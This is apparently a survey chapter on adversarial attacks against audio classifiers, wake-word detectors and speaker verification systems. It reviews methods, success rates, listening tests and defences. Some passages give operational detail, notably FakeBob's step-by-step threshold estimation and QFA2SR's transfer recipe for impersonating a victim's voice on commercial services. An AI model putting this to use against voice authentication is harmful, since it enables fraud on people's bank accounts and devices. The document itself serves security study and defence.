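Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips, 50 for each of the ten command words, and tried to get each one classified as each of the other nine words. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within 500 rounds. The median time was 37 seconds per clip on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time. Alzantot and colleagues did not report a control with random noise of the same size. This control would matter most for the untargeted result, since random noise alone might be enough to cause errors in a network that already misclassifies one clip in ten.

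To keep the noise quiet, the algorithm changed only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in each sample it altered. A 16-bit sample runs from −32,768 to 32,767, and its lowest 8 bits can change it by at most 255:

255 / 32,768 ≈ 0.8% of full scale

That is 42 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold, but many recordings are far quieter than that maximum. If a clip peaks at 5% of full scale, the largest change is about 16% of the peak, or only 16 dB below it. Warden's filter for silent recordings removed only those whose average amplitude was under 0.4% of full scale, so in the quietest remaining clips, the noise can exceed a typical sample of the recording. Vadillo and Santana (2020) also object to this limit in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, because it caps the change to each sample without guaranteeing that people will hear little distortion.

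Alzantot and colleagues also asked 23 people to label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners chose the original word for 89%, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. They only had to name the word, not say whether the clip sounded odd. The test included no clean clips, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from the noise. Vadillo and Santana cite another experiment on the same dataset in which listeners identified 93.5% of clean clips and 92.0% of altered ones, so ordinary mishearing may account for many of the mistakes in the first test.

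Every attack in this experiment reached the classifier as a file. Alzantot and colleagues left playing the clips through a loudspeaker to later work.

### Gradients after all

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through the MFCC stage back to the waveform, which avoided the obstacle that had led to the genetic algorithm. Vadillo and Santana could do the same because they built their command classifier partly on Carlini and Wagner's released code.

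They used DeepFool, a method from image research that searches for the nearest wrong label. If the current label is t, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other label j as

d_j ≈ |z_t − z_j| / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_j‖

The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is how fast the gap can close as the sound changes. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2 and "left" by 3, and the denominators are 10 and 30. The distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so DeepFool moves toward "left" even though "no" has the higher score. It takes a step, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes.

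In a preliminary test, this fooled the network on 99.9% of inputs. Vadillo and Santana thought the perturbations were clearly imperceptible, so they moved on to a harder problem.

### One perturbation for many commands

They next looked for universal perturbations. Like Neekhara and colleagues, they built each one up from a set of training clips, but they used DeepFool to find each addition and kept it only if the perturbation then fooled the classifier on a larger share of all the training clips. Without that check, the success rate fluctuated from step to step.

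Some perturbations only had to work on recordings of one word, while others had to work on recordings from all twelve labels. The table gives the share of unseen clips whose label changed, counting only clips that the network originally classified correctly. The second network has the same layers but different parameters and a different MFCC calculation.

| Label | Perturbation for this label | The same, on a second network | Perturbation for all labels |
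|---|---|---|---|
| No | 84% | 7% | 66% |
| Go | 80% | 32% | 63% |
| Yes | 74% | 67% | 66% |
| Off | 73% | 38% | 69% |
| Stop | 62% | 25% | 43% |
| Left | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Silence | 19% | 13% | 19% |

Across all twelve labels, the general perturbation changed 47% of the answers on the original network and 39% on the second. This drop is much smaller than the one for the single-word "no" perturbation, and Vadillo and Santana suggest that a perturbation required to work across many words may also transfer better between networks.

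A dominant label probably explains the zero for "left". *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) found that a universal perturbation tends to push most inputs towards one label. If that label was "left" here, recordings of "left" would still be classified correctly, while other words would be misclassified as "left". The attack would then produce much the same error each time, even though it was designed only to cause errors of any kind.

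These perturbations are easier to hear than their measured levels suggest. The single-word versions averaged between −40 and −48 dB relative to the speech's peak, except when added to silence, and earlier papers had accepted perturbations as loud as −32 dB. Vadillo and Santana played them to 18 people. The listeners named the right command for about 94% of all clips, clean and altered, and made fewer mistakes on the altered ones. In a second test, they heard a clean clip and its altered version, then said which of the two a third clip repeated. They were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

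People still heard the right word, but on most recordings they also noticed something wrong. Much of the noise can be heard in the quiet before and after the word, which a peak measurement doesn't capture. Vadillo and Santana propose comparing average amplitudes separately for the word and its background. One sound sample on their page *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification* measures −32 dB by the usual method and −8 dB by theirs.

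### Timing and live speech

A perturbation computed for an audio file lines up with the speech sample by sample, but someone playing a sound near a person who is talking can't align it that precisely. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) shifted perturbations made with the 2018 genetic algorithm and found that even a small lag quickly weakened them.

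Ishida and Ono kept the gradient-free approach but scored each candidate at nine lags of up to half a second either way. Their search jointly minimised the average confidence in the correct word, the variation in that confidence between lags, and the change in the MFCCs. The variation matters because an attack with a low average can still fail at a few lags. In one comparison for the word "down", two perturbations had the same average, but only the one with less variation worked at every lag.

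The clips last one second, so a perturbation that tolerates a timing shift of half a second either way could play in a loop. Ishida and Ono achieved this tolerance for six of the ten words, but their test was small, with one selected perturbation per word, each made for one known recording. They counted an attack as successful when confidence in the correct word fell below 0.49, which doesn't always mean the classifier gave a wrong answer.

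Other methods use a universal perturbation that does not need precise timing. AdvPulse (2020) uses perturbations shorter than a second, and *Safety in Embodied AI* lists it as a white-box physical attack tested on command recordings. *AudioFool* (2023) is also universal and needs no synchronisation.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, tried to disrupt a command while someone was still saying it. Their attack plays five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and controls only their timing. They ran a slow search with access to the whole clip to find good moments for the bursts. They then trained a network to predict those moments from the part of the word it had received so far, updating its prediction every hundredth of a second.

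With the bursts at full volume, the live attack changed the classifier's answer in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the search, which had access to the whole clip. Random noise did clearly worse than both. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the network imitating the search imperfectly rather than from having to act before the word is complete. The live attack's timing differed from the search's by 0.114 seconds on average, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had received the complete word.

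Gong and colleagues' attack was untargeted, and they simulated it without the distortion of a real room. The bursts are audible but resemble the buzzing of a faulty loudspeaker, so a listener might not suspect an attack.

### Newer classifiers

Current networks make fewer mistakes on ordinary recordings. The classifier in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) has about 24 million parameters and labels 94.56% of unaltered test clips correctly. That paper concerns poisoned training data, and its accuracy figure doesn't show how accurately the network would label perturbed clips.

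Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. They used five gradient-based methods to attack BC-ResNet-8, a convolutional network known for its high accuracy on standard audio tests. For their main experiment, they kept 1,000 clips on which the attacks had worked, 100 from each of ten commands. The newer design is therefore still vulnerable on all ten commands, but the attacks' success rate can't be calculated from this sample because it excludes failed attacks.

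They do give a success rate for one attack without gradients, LocalSearch, and it is only 0.3%. Alzantot and colleagues achieved 100% in 2018 with the same kind of access, but they used a genetic algorithm. LocalSearch comes from image research and alters a few pixels at a time, which may suit sound badly. The low rate is therefore better evidence of LocalSearch's weakness than of BC-ResNet-8's robustness. Running the genetic algorithm on the newer network would be a fairer comparison.

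### What a wrong command can do

An attacker who can feed files into a classifier could usually send a plain recording of "off" and get the same result. Gong and colleagues make a similar point about replaying a prepared clip near a device: if the owner is present, any unexpected command is suspicious, and if nobody is there, the attacker has no need to disguise it. Perturbations are useful mainly when the attacker wants to change someone else's command as it is spoken, or to hide a command in a sound that people nearby will ignore. The timing-tolerant and live attacks try to change someone else's command, and their results are much weaker than those for files.

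The short list of labels limits what an attacker can make the system do. If a lamp accepts only "on" and "off", the worst outcome is a lamp in the wrong state. If a moving machine obeys "stop", any misclassification of that word is dangerous, even as "unknown word", because the machine keeps moving. An untargeted attack, the easiest kind to carry out, is therefore enough. To make a stationary machine start, the attacker needs the classifier to output "go", which requires a targeted attack or a universal perturbation whose dominant label happens to be "go".

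Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, worry about voice control in rescue, military and emergency work, where an error could be fatal. They give the hypothetical example of a patient whose request for medical help is transcribed as a message that all is well. This example involves transcription rather than a fixed list of commands.

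The ordinary error rate of command classifiers is already a reason to avoid such uses. A machine that misses "stop" once in every eight or ten attempts needs a physical switch even if no one attacks it. An attacker can still use a perturbation to cause a failure at a chosen moment, but the operator can use the switch to stop the machine.

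## Wake-word detectors that listen all the time

Unlike a command classifier, a wake-word detector has to check audio continuously for as long as the device has power. Its model has to be small because it does this on cheap hardware.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The model for one of its wake words, "Computer", was smaller than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half of the processor's time. The detector scored its certainty from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.57 woke the device. While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the device's own sound makes the word harder to detect. Scores between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as near misses, and the Echo uploaded nothing after them.

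The detector applies its threshold to a sliding window that covers the latest stretch of sound and moves forward in small steps. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google detector whose features come from frames that start 10 milliseconds apart. The model has about 320,000 parameters, compared with 24 million in the recent command classifier.

### One error in 3.6 million

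A detector that decides every 10 milliseconds makes 100 decisions a second, or 360,000 an hour. To wake by mistake only once in ten hours, it can make only one error in 3.6 million decisions. A model that was wrong about one window in 10,000 would make 36 errors an hour. They wouldn't all be separate false alarms, because neighbouring windows share most of their sound and a single confusing word can cause a run of errors. Even so, that error rate would be far too high for a wake-word detector, though it would be excellent for a command classifier.

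As in speaker verification, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, a month-long home study from 2024, recorded 2,552 exchanges with Alexa. Alexa missed 69 requests and woke by mistake 15 times.

### The second check

In 2017, Amazon added a larger model in the cloud to recheck sounds that the device accepts as the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues found cloud checks on speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, although the Apple system described earlier does all its checking on the device. If Amazon's cloud model rejected the wake word, the Echo stopped sending audio and turned off its light within one or two seconds. By then it had uploaded at least a second or two of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud model also accepted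 a false wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

The second check makes it harder to trick a device into waking, because the sound has to pass both models. It does nothing against an attacker who wants to keep the device asleep. That attacker only has to defeat the small model, since the cloud receives no sound until the small model accepts it.

### What an attacker gains

Suppression stops the device from waking when its owner says the wake phrase, which could matter to someone who relies on the assistant to call for help. But the owner will usually notice that the device isn't responding, and an attacker in the same room could get the same result by unplugging it.

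False activation wakes the device when nobody has said the wake phrase. This alone does little for an attacker, because the device only lights up and sends a short recording to the manufacturer, not to the attacker. To buy something or unlock a door, the attacker also needs a command that the assistant transcribes correctly and carries out. A smart speaker wakes for any voice, so a disguised wake-up, like a disguised command, is useful mainly when someone is there to hear it.

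A household loses some privacy even without an attacker. In 2019, news organisations reported that manufacturers' employees were listening to voice assistant recordings to transcribe and label them, and several companies paused the practice.

Amazon's defenses make it harder for an attacker to wake devices in many homes with one broadcast. Schönherr and colleagues found 50 audio fingerprints stored on the Echo, mostly of Amazon's own advertisements, which the device uses to recognize and ignore those recordings. Amazon's servers also check whether many devices are reporting the same sound at the same moment and, if so, signal them to stop responding.

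### Music that kept Alexa asleep

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, tried to stop a real Amazon Echo from detecting its wake word. They targeted the wake-word model partly because Amazon updated it much less often than its cloud models. They couldn't compute gradients on it, so they built a surrogate from an architecture Amazon's researchers had published. They trained the surrogate on large collections of speech, then adapted it with 100 recordings of "Alexa" from ten people, which they expanded to 2,000 by varying the speed, tempo and volume. In tests with live sound, the surrogate detected 91% of the wake words and the Echo 92%.

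The perturbation took the form of a tune on a synthetic guitar. To imitate a plucked string, the synthesiser starts each note with a short burst of random values and calculates every later sample from two earlier ones:

y_n = γ · (y_(n−D) + y_(n−D−1)) / 2

Here D is the length of one vibration in samples, and γ controls how quickly the note fades. At 16,000 samples a second, a 200 Hz note has D = 80. Li and colleagues could calculate how each note's pitch and volume affected the surrogate's loss, so they used projected gradient descent to adjust the notes instead of individual audio samples. As they did this, they simulated the echoes of different rooms and added a masking penalty like the one Qin and colleagues used. The music had no effect on the Amazon Echo without the simulated echoes.

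They played the tune from a laptop between 1.4 and 2.3 metres from the Echo, in a home, while two people said "Alexa" from various positions. The speech averaged 70 dBA, a measure of loudness weighted towards the frequencies people hear best. Adding up their results for all positions gives the following totals:

| Loudness of the music | Times the Echo woke | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 20 of 270 | 7% |
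| 60 dBA | 27 of 270 | 10% |
| 50 dBA | 62 of 270 | 23% |
| 40 dBA | 107 of 270 | 40% |

Li and colleagues also ran a control that many attack papers omit. With the laptop at its furthest position, they played real guitar music, random tunes and random single notes at 70 dBA, and the Echo still woke 264 times out of 270. When they played the computed tune at the same distance and loudness, the Echo woke 14 times out of 90. The suppression therefore came from the choice of notes rather than from music in general.

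The main reported result is a fall in the F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%. F1 combines recall (the share of wake words detected) with precision (the share of detections that were correct). The reported precision under attack is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of false positives as relatively uncommon. A precision of 11% with a recall of 10% would mean about eight false wakes for every correct one, so the direct counts in the table are easier to trust.

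The tune had to overlap the wake word to work. When it started a second after the word, the Echo woke every time. Playing the tune in a loop reduced this to 4 times out of 90, so an attacker doesn't need precise timing if the music is already playing. The evidence comes from two speakers in one home, with ten attempts per position, and nobody tested whether listeners found the tune odd.

Plain noise can also keep some assistants from waking. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) played recorded wake phrases over white noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, where the noise has about a third of the speech's energy, Siri woke for 20% of the phrases, Samsung's Bixby for none and Google Assistant for 70%. All three woke reliably at 15 dB or above.

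### Words that wake devices by mistake

Studies of false activation have mostly used ordinary speech. Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached light sensors to their indicator lights. They played each day-long sample of television, news or recorded speech twice and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers then discarded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

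The results for 13 days of English audio, or 312 hours, are as follows:

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 14 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 |

At 360,000 decisions an hour, the figure for "Alexa" would be one error in about 1.1 million decisions. A normal home would have fewer errors per day, because people don't talk around the clock. Playing the audio once would probably have revealed fewer triggers than playing it twice.

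The cloud models accepted about half of these triggers, depending on the wake word. If the device and cloud models made unrelated mistakes, the cloud check would catch nearly all of them, so the same sounds seem to cause errors in both. Microsoft's cloud check accepted only 8 of 197, compensating for a device that woke far too easily.

Many of the triggers sound like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke the device listening for "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa, but six hours of recorded noise without speech didn't wake any device.

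Schönherr and colleagues then looked for triggers systematically, by playing 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices. To predict which words would work, they counted how many speech sounds had to change to turn the wake word into the other word:

distance = (s · substitutions + d · deletions + i · insertions) / sounds in the wake word

The best weights were 1.46 for substituting a sound, 1.30 for deleting one and 0.24 for inserting one, so a missing sound counted more than five times as much as an extra one. Turning "Alexa", which has six sounds, into "a lesson" requires deleting the "k" and inserting an "n". The distance between them is therefore (1.30 + 0.24) / 6, or about 0.26, before a further adjustment for which sounds change. In a test that set the weights without using data for "Alexa", 24 of the 100 words closest to it woke the Echo. In transcripts of real dinner parties, the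 method found phrases such as "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon".

Some words wake a detector without sounding much like its wake word. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot, 52 of which differed from "Alexa" by at least three letters in a simplified phonetic spelling. *FakeWake* (2021) used a genetic algorithm to evolve words instead of audio samples, and found 965 that woke at least one of eight smart speakers. It concluded that detectors rely heavily on short snippets of a word, such as the "ks" in "Alexa", so a word containing the right snippet can wake a speaker even if the rest doesn't match.

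This would also explain why extra sounds matter so little in the distance formula. But it can't be the full explanation, because "a lesson" has no "ks" sound and still woke Alexa.

Most of these words don't meet the definition of adversarial input, because a listener can hear why the device woke. Wang and colleagues evolved spellings such as "ilexsar" and "hey sirr e", which woke an Echo and Siri every time a synthetic voice read them aloud. They point out that people might also mistake these for the real wake words.

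### Training on near misses

Developers can reduce such mistakes by adding near-miss phrases to the training data, labelled as something other than the wake word. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that these phrases are often scarce in ordinary training data.

The researchers generated near misses for "Hey Google" by adding, removing or replacing letters. One edit can give "Hey Poogle", and two can give "Rey Gougle". A speech synthesiser read the phrases in a wide range of voices, and the researchers replaced a tenth of the detector's negative training examples with the resulting audio. They used up to 10,000 different phrases, and training on only ten gave much worse results.

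They measured the result as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random "Hey Google" scores higher than a random near miss. On synthetic near misses with three edits, the AUC rose from 96.9% to 98.8%. The share of pairs in which the near miss scored higher therefore fell from 3.1% to 1.2%, which is the 61% improvement the paper reports. The reduction in false wakes in a home could differ, because it would depend on the threshold and on how often people say such phrases. On ordinary speech, the AUC barely changed, from 99.65% to 99.63%. On recordings of people saying natural near misses, it rose from 97.8% to 98.9%, even though all the detector's training speech was synthetic.

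A detector that rejects near-miss phrases such as "Hey Poogle" may still be vulnerable to a computed perturbation. A person could say these phrases, and the same ones can test any detector. A perturbation follows the gradients of a particular model and can change the features in ways that no voice would. Near misses also test only false activation, so they don't show whether background music can stop a device from detecting its wake word.

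Training a detector to resist one set of near misses may not make it resist another. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on 3,779 natural near-miss phrases read by the synthesiser, and it scored 99.0% on recordings of people saying those phrases. On the misspelt phrases it scored 91.7%, below the 96.9% scored by the detector with no near-miss training. Testing the retrained model against computed perturbations would require computing new ones for it.

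### Evidence from recent assistants

There are few tests on recent commercial devices. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that near-miss words still woke all four devices they tried, though Bixby responded only 70 to 80% of the time. They also tried distorted wake phrases that were supposed to be unintelligible to people, but none of the models recognised them. They did not test computed suppression, so the music result is based on an Echo from 2019.

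Accidental waking is still a practical problem. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) found that 71% of the distinct utterances a mobile assistant couldn't handle came from unintended activations. This figure doesn't measure how often false wakes happen in everyday use, because the dataset leaves out requests the assistant handled and counts repeated utterances only once.

*SUAD* (2025) describes a different way to deliberately wake current phones, which is to send voice commands as ultrasound through a solid surface, such as a table, that the phone is resting on. The median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8% across six smartphones. The commands imitated the owner's voice and were hidden by being inaudible. The researchers' defence is a computed ultrasonic perturbation that the phone plays continuously. It disrupts the hidden commands while leaving spoken ones usable,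 and it blocked more than 98% of the attacks.

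## Speaker identification and verification

A wake-word detector responds to its phrase no matter who says it. A device or bank that needs to know who is talking must run another model, which compares the new speech with recordings the person supplied earlier and returns a score. An attacker tries to push that score across the decision threshold.

### Enrolment and the threshold

Enrolment usually takes several recordings, so the system has to combine their embeddings into one reference. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that simply averages the n enrolment embeddings:

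p = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n

Two learned parameters then convert the usual cosine score into a probability that the voices match. Other systems compare the score directly with a threshold. The threshold rule is still current, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes it along with three common kinds of embedding network: x-vector, ECAPA-TDNN and ResNet.

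Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three enrolment recordings gave (3, 4.5), (2.5, 4) and (3.5, 3.5). Their average is p = (3, 4), which has length 5. An impostor's speech gives e = (4, 0), so the score is

(4 · 3 + 0 · 4) / (4 · 5) = 0.6

With a threshold of 0.7, the system rejects the impostor. If a perturbation moves the embedding to (4, 0.5), the score rises to 0.69, still too low. At (4, 1), the score is 0.78 and the system accepts. The impostor's embedding is still 39 degrees from the victim's reference, but the system only checks whether the score clears the threshold.

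Researchers often summarise the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A low equal error rate shows that a system separates ordinary voices well, but it does not measure how the system handles perturbed ones.

### Systems that must name someone

Suppose three people have enrolled, the threshold is 0.7, and a stranger's voice scores 0.62 against Anna, 0.55 against Ben and 0.31 against Carla. What the stranger has to do to pass as Ben depends on the type of system:

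| System | Answer without an attack | What it takes to pass as Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Anna | Ben's score must be the highest |
| Open-set identification | Nobody | Ben's score must be the highest and at least 0.7 |
| Verification of a claim to be Ben | Reject | Ben's score must be at least 0.7 |

A closed-set speaker identification system matches every voice to an enrolled speaker, even when the voice is a stranger's, so it can't protect an account. An attack on such a system is meaningful only if the system identifies an enrolled speaker as someone else, or identifies any speaker as a person the attacker chose in advance.

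In an open-set system, an untargeted attacker can choose which enrolled speaker to impersonate. The stranger above is only 0.08 short of being accepted as Anna, so an attacker who would settle for any identity would aim for hers. The more people enrol, the more likely it is that one of them has a voice close to the attacker's.

### Impersonation and evasion

Most research concerns impersonation, for example by a thief who wants access to someone's bank account or a guest who wants to order something through the owner's smart speaker.

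Evasion has the opposite goal, which is to stop the system from recognising a voice it knows. The speaker may be a fraudster whose earlier calls a bank has recorded, a journalist's source, or someone who posts recordings under a pseudonym and doesn't want them linked to a named account. An attacker can also disturb a legitimate user's speech so that the system locks that user out.

Evading recognition is mathematically easier than impersonating someone, but it may be harder in practice for a person protecting their privacy. An impersonator can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Someone who publishes a recording usually doesn't know which model will analyse it, can't test the result, and fails if any later model recognises the voice.

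There is also less evidence on evasion than on impersonation. Several papers report "untargeted" attacks on open-set systems, but these attacks make the system accept a stranger as one of the enrolled people, no matter which, and that is still impersonation.

### The first attacks on verification

Kreuk and colleagues had full access to their network and took a single step along the sign of the gradient, the method Goodfellow and colleagues had used on images. They changed the features that enter the network, either a mel spectrum or MFCCs, and then rebuilt a sound from the altered features. They trained separate networks on two collections of speech, YOHO and NTIMIT, and measured how often each network accepted the wrong person:

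| Network attacked | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO, MFCCs | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 11.0% | 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, MFCCs | 1.7% | 82.1% |
| YOHO, MFCCs, attack computed on an NTIMIT mel network | 12% | 46% |
| YOHO, MFCCs, attack computed on a YOHO mel network | 16% | 46% |

The last two rows test transfer. The surrogate used different features in both cases, and different training speech in one, but it had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who knows nothing about a commercial system wouldn't have that advantage.

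These were also weak systems. The YOHO networks were trained on about 15.6 hours of speech, compared with 333 hours for a Google dataset that the paper mentions. The NTIMIT network with MFCCs was only 82% accurate before the attack, even though it accepted few impostors. If about half the trials came from genuine speakers, it must have rejected roughly a third of them. Under attack its accuracy fell to 10%, so it rejected nearly all the genuine speakers and accepted most impostors. The same one-step method therefore worked for both evasion and impersonation.

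Kreuk and colleagues asked listeners to match a clip to its original or altered version. The listeners were right 54% of the time, close to guessing. Both versions had been rebuilt from their features, so any damage from the rebuilding was present in both. The test shows that the perturbation was hard to hear in rebuilt speech, but listeners might still be able to tell an altered clip from an untouched recording.

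### FakeBob

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, dropped the need for access to the model. Their attack, FakeBob, requires only that the system return its scores and its decision. It estimates the gradient from those answers:

∇L ≈ (1 / mσ) · Σ L(x + σu_j) · u_j

Here u_1 to u_m are random noise signals, with m = 50 and σ = 0.001. The signals come in pairs of exact opposites. If adding one raises the victim's score and adding its opposite lowers it, the attacker should move the recording towards the first. The formula combines all 50 results into one direction, and FakeBob then makes the same kind of clipped step as projected gradient descent. Each step takes 50 queries.

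To pass as a chosen person t in an open-set system, the attacker minimises

L = max(θ, highest score of anyone else) − S_t

where S_t is the victim's score and θ is the threshold. The loss reaches zero when the victim has the top score and it equals the threshold. FakeBob can also aim for a margin κ beyond that point, which makes the result more likely to survive a change of model or a noisy room.

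The difficulty is that the system doesn't reveal θ. If the attacker guesses too low, the attack stops before the system accepts the voice, while a guess that is far too high wastes queries. FakeBob finds a value just above the threshold as follows:

1. Submit a voice that the system rejects, and note its highest score.
2. Set a first guess one tenth above that score.
3. Alter the voice in small steps to raise its score towards the guess.
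4. If the system accepts the voice on the way, stop and use the current score as the estimate.
5. If the score reaches the guess and the system still rejects the voice, raise the guess by the same amount and return to step 3.

For example, a rejected voice might score 1.0 on a system whose threshold is 1.45. The attacker would try guesses of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 without success. On the way to 1.5, the system might accept the voice at 1.46, and the attacker would take 1.46 as the estimate. Chen and colleagues tried five thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84 on one system. Their estimates were at most 0.03 too high, and each took 10 to 14 minutes.

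The main tests of FakeBob used two older statistical designs, i-vector and GMM. In open-set identification, it made both systems identify the speaker as the chosen person in 99% of attempts, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB. The attack took 86 steps on average on the i-vector system, or 4,300 queries and 38 minutes, and 38 steps and under four minutes on the GMM system. Impersonating someone of the other sex was harder, taking 140 steps on the i-vector system compared with 32 for someone of the same sex.

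These two systems had loose thresholds and let in 8% and 11% of strangers without any attack. This is unlikely to explain FakeBob's 99% success rate, because all its attempts also succeeded on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service that wrongly accepted only 0.15% of voices. Those attempts took an average of 2,500 queries.

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) describes FakeBob's running time of several minutes as a limit on its real-world use. The delay would matter for live speech, but an attacker who uploads a finished file can wait. The number of queries is the bigger obstacle for that attacker. Jingdong, another Chinese provider, allowed 500 queries a day and charged 500 yuan per 1,000 queries, so 2,500 queries would take five days, cost 1,250 yuan and leave a conspicuous record.

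Microsoft's Azure service returned no scores for open-set identification, so Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on their own GMM system and submitted the resulting audio to Azure. Azure identified the speaker as the intended person in 26% of attempts at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 dB, and in 34% when they added more noise, lowering the ratio to 2.2 dB. Azure's verification service, which required a set phrase, was much harder to fool. It returned an error for 190 of 200 samples because they were too noisy, and accepted one of the other ten, so the noise check seems to have stopped more attacks than the speaker model did. The paper reports a success rate of 10%, which counts only the ten samples that passed the noise check. The rate across all 200 was 0.5%.

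Louder perturbations are also easier to hear. People reported noise in 11% of clean recordings, 20% of adversarial recordings with perturbations too quiet to work after playback through a loudspeaker, and 85% of those with perturbations loud enough to work. The noise didn't disguise the speaker, though. When listeners compared an adversarial recording with a clean one of the same person, 55% said the voices matched, about the same as for two clean recordings (54%). A bank clerk might therefore notice a noisy line and a voice that isn't the customer's, but hear nothing that explains why the system accepted the voice.

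### Attacks without test queries

Guangke Chen, who also led the work on FakeBob, later developed an attack that does not query the target system while the recording is being prepared. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker prepares the recording entirely on surrogate models and sends the target only the finished version. The attacker has some recordings of the victim, perhaps from social media, but not necessarily the ones the victim used to enrol.

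Ordinary perturbations rarely work under these conditions because they fit the surrogate too closely. QFA2SR uses a loss that simply raises the victim's score, attacks four different surrogates at once, and randomly distorts the recording while computing each step. The distortions include echoes, background noise, speed changes, and missing stretches of sound or frequency. A perturbation that still works after all of these is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

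Chen and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured how often Azure's open-set service named the chosen person. The standard attack managed 19%. The new loss raised this to 27%, the four surrogates to 43%, and the random distortions to 90%. Results on other services were lower:

| Service and task | Success with the victim's own enrolment recordings | Success with other recordings of the victim |
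|---|---|---|
| Azure, open-set identification | 90% | 83% |
| iFlytek, open-set identification | 46% | 40% |
| Talentedsoft, open-set identification | 40% | 27% |
| Jingdong, verification | not tested | 66% |
| Azure, verification | not tested | 62% |

The last column shows the realistic case, since an outsider is unlikely to have the enrolment recordings. Without them, attacks on Talentedsoft succeeded a third less often.

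The attacker needs recordings of only the victim, even if many other people have enrolled. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of enrolled speakers from 10 to 1,000 on open-source systems, targeted attacks succeeded slightly less often on some of them. Untargeted attacks succeeded more often, as one would expect, since a stranger could be mistaken for more people.

In tests with six volunteers as victims, QFA2SR also worked through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres away, with success rates of 60% on Google Assistant, 46% on Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie.

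The paper calls these perturbations imperceptible, but the signal-to-noise ratio was only 11 to 12 dB, so the noise had about a quarter of the speech's amplitude. Software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the recordings about 1.2, near the bottom of its scale. In the listening test, listeners were asked whether the recording and a clean clip of the victim came from the same speaker, not whether they noticed the noise. Only 20% of answers were yes, so the impersonation evidently didn't fool them.

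All the vendors received reports of the attack, and Talentedsoft planned a fix, so the same recordings may no longer work.

### The 2025 playback dataset

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, studied playback on a much larger scale. They attacked four neural speaker models with equal error rates of 1 to 2% on ordinary speech. Their clips, each about four seconds long, came from audiobook recordings of 5,669 speakers. They used projected gradient descent to alter one speaker's clip until the model accepted it as another speaker's, changing each sample by at most 1% of full scale.

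The researchers then played the altered clips through three loudspeakers (about $50 to $300) in a soundproof studio and recorded them on three phones (about $310 to $900). The phone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. Including the original files, the AdvSV 2.0 dataset contains 629,735 samples, or about 800 hours of audio.

The table shows the share of clips that the model accepted as the intended person. The playback results are averages over the nine pairs of devices.

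| Model attacked | Models used to compute the attack | As a file | After playback | After playback, with replay simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | ECAPA itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | The other three | 70% | 58% | 76% |
| RawNet | RawNet itself | 100% | 34% | 67% |
| RawNet | The other three | 89% | 80% | 81% |

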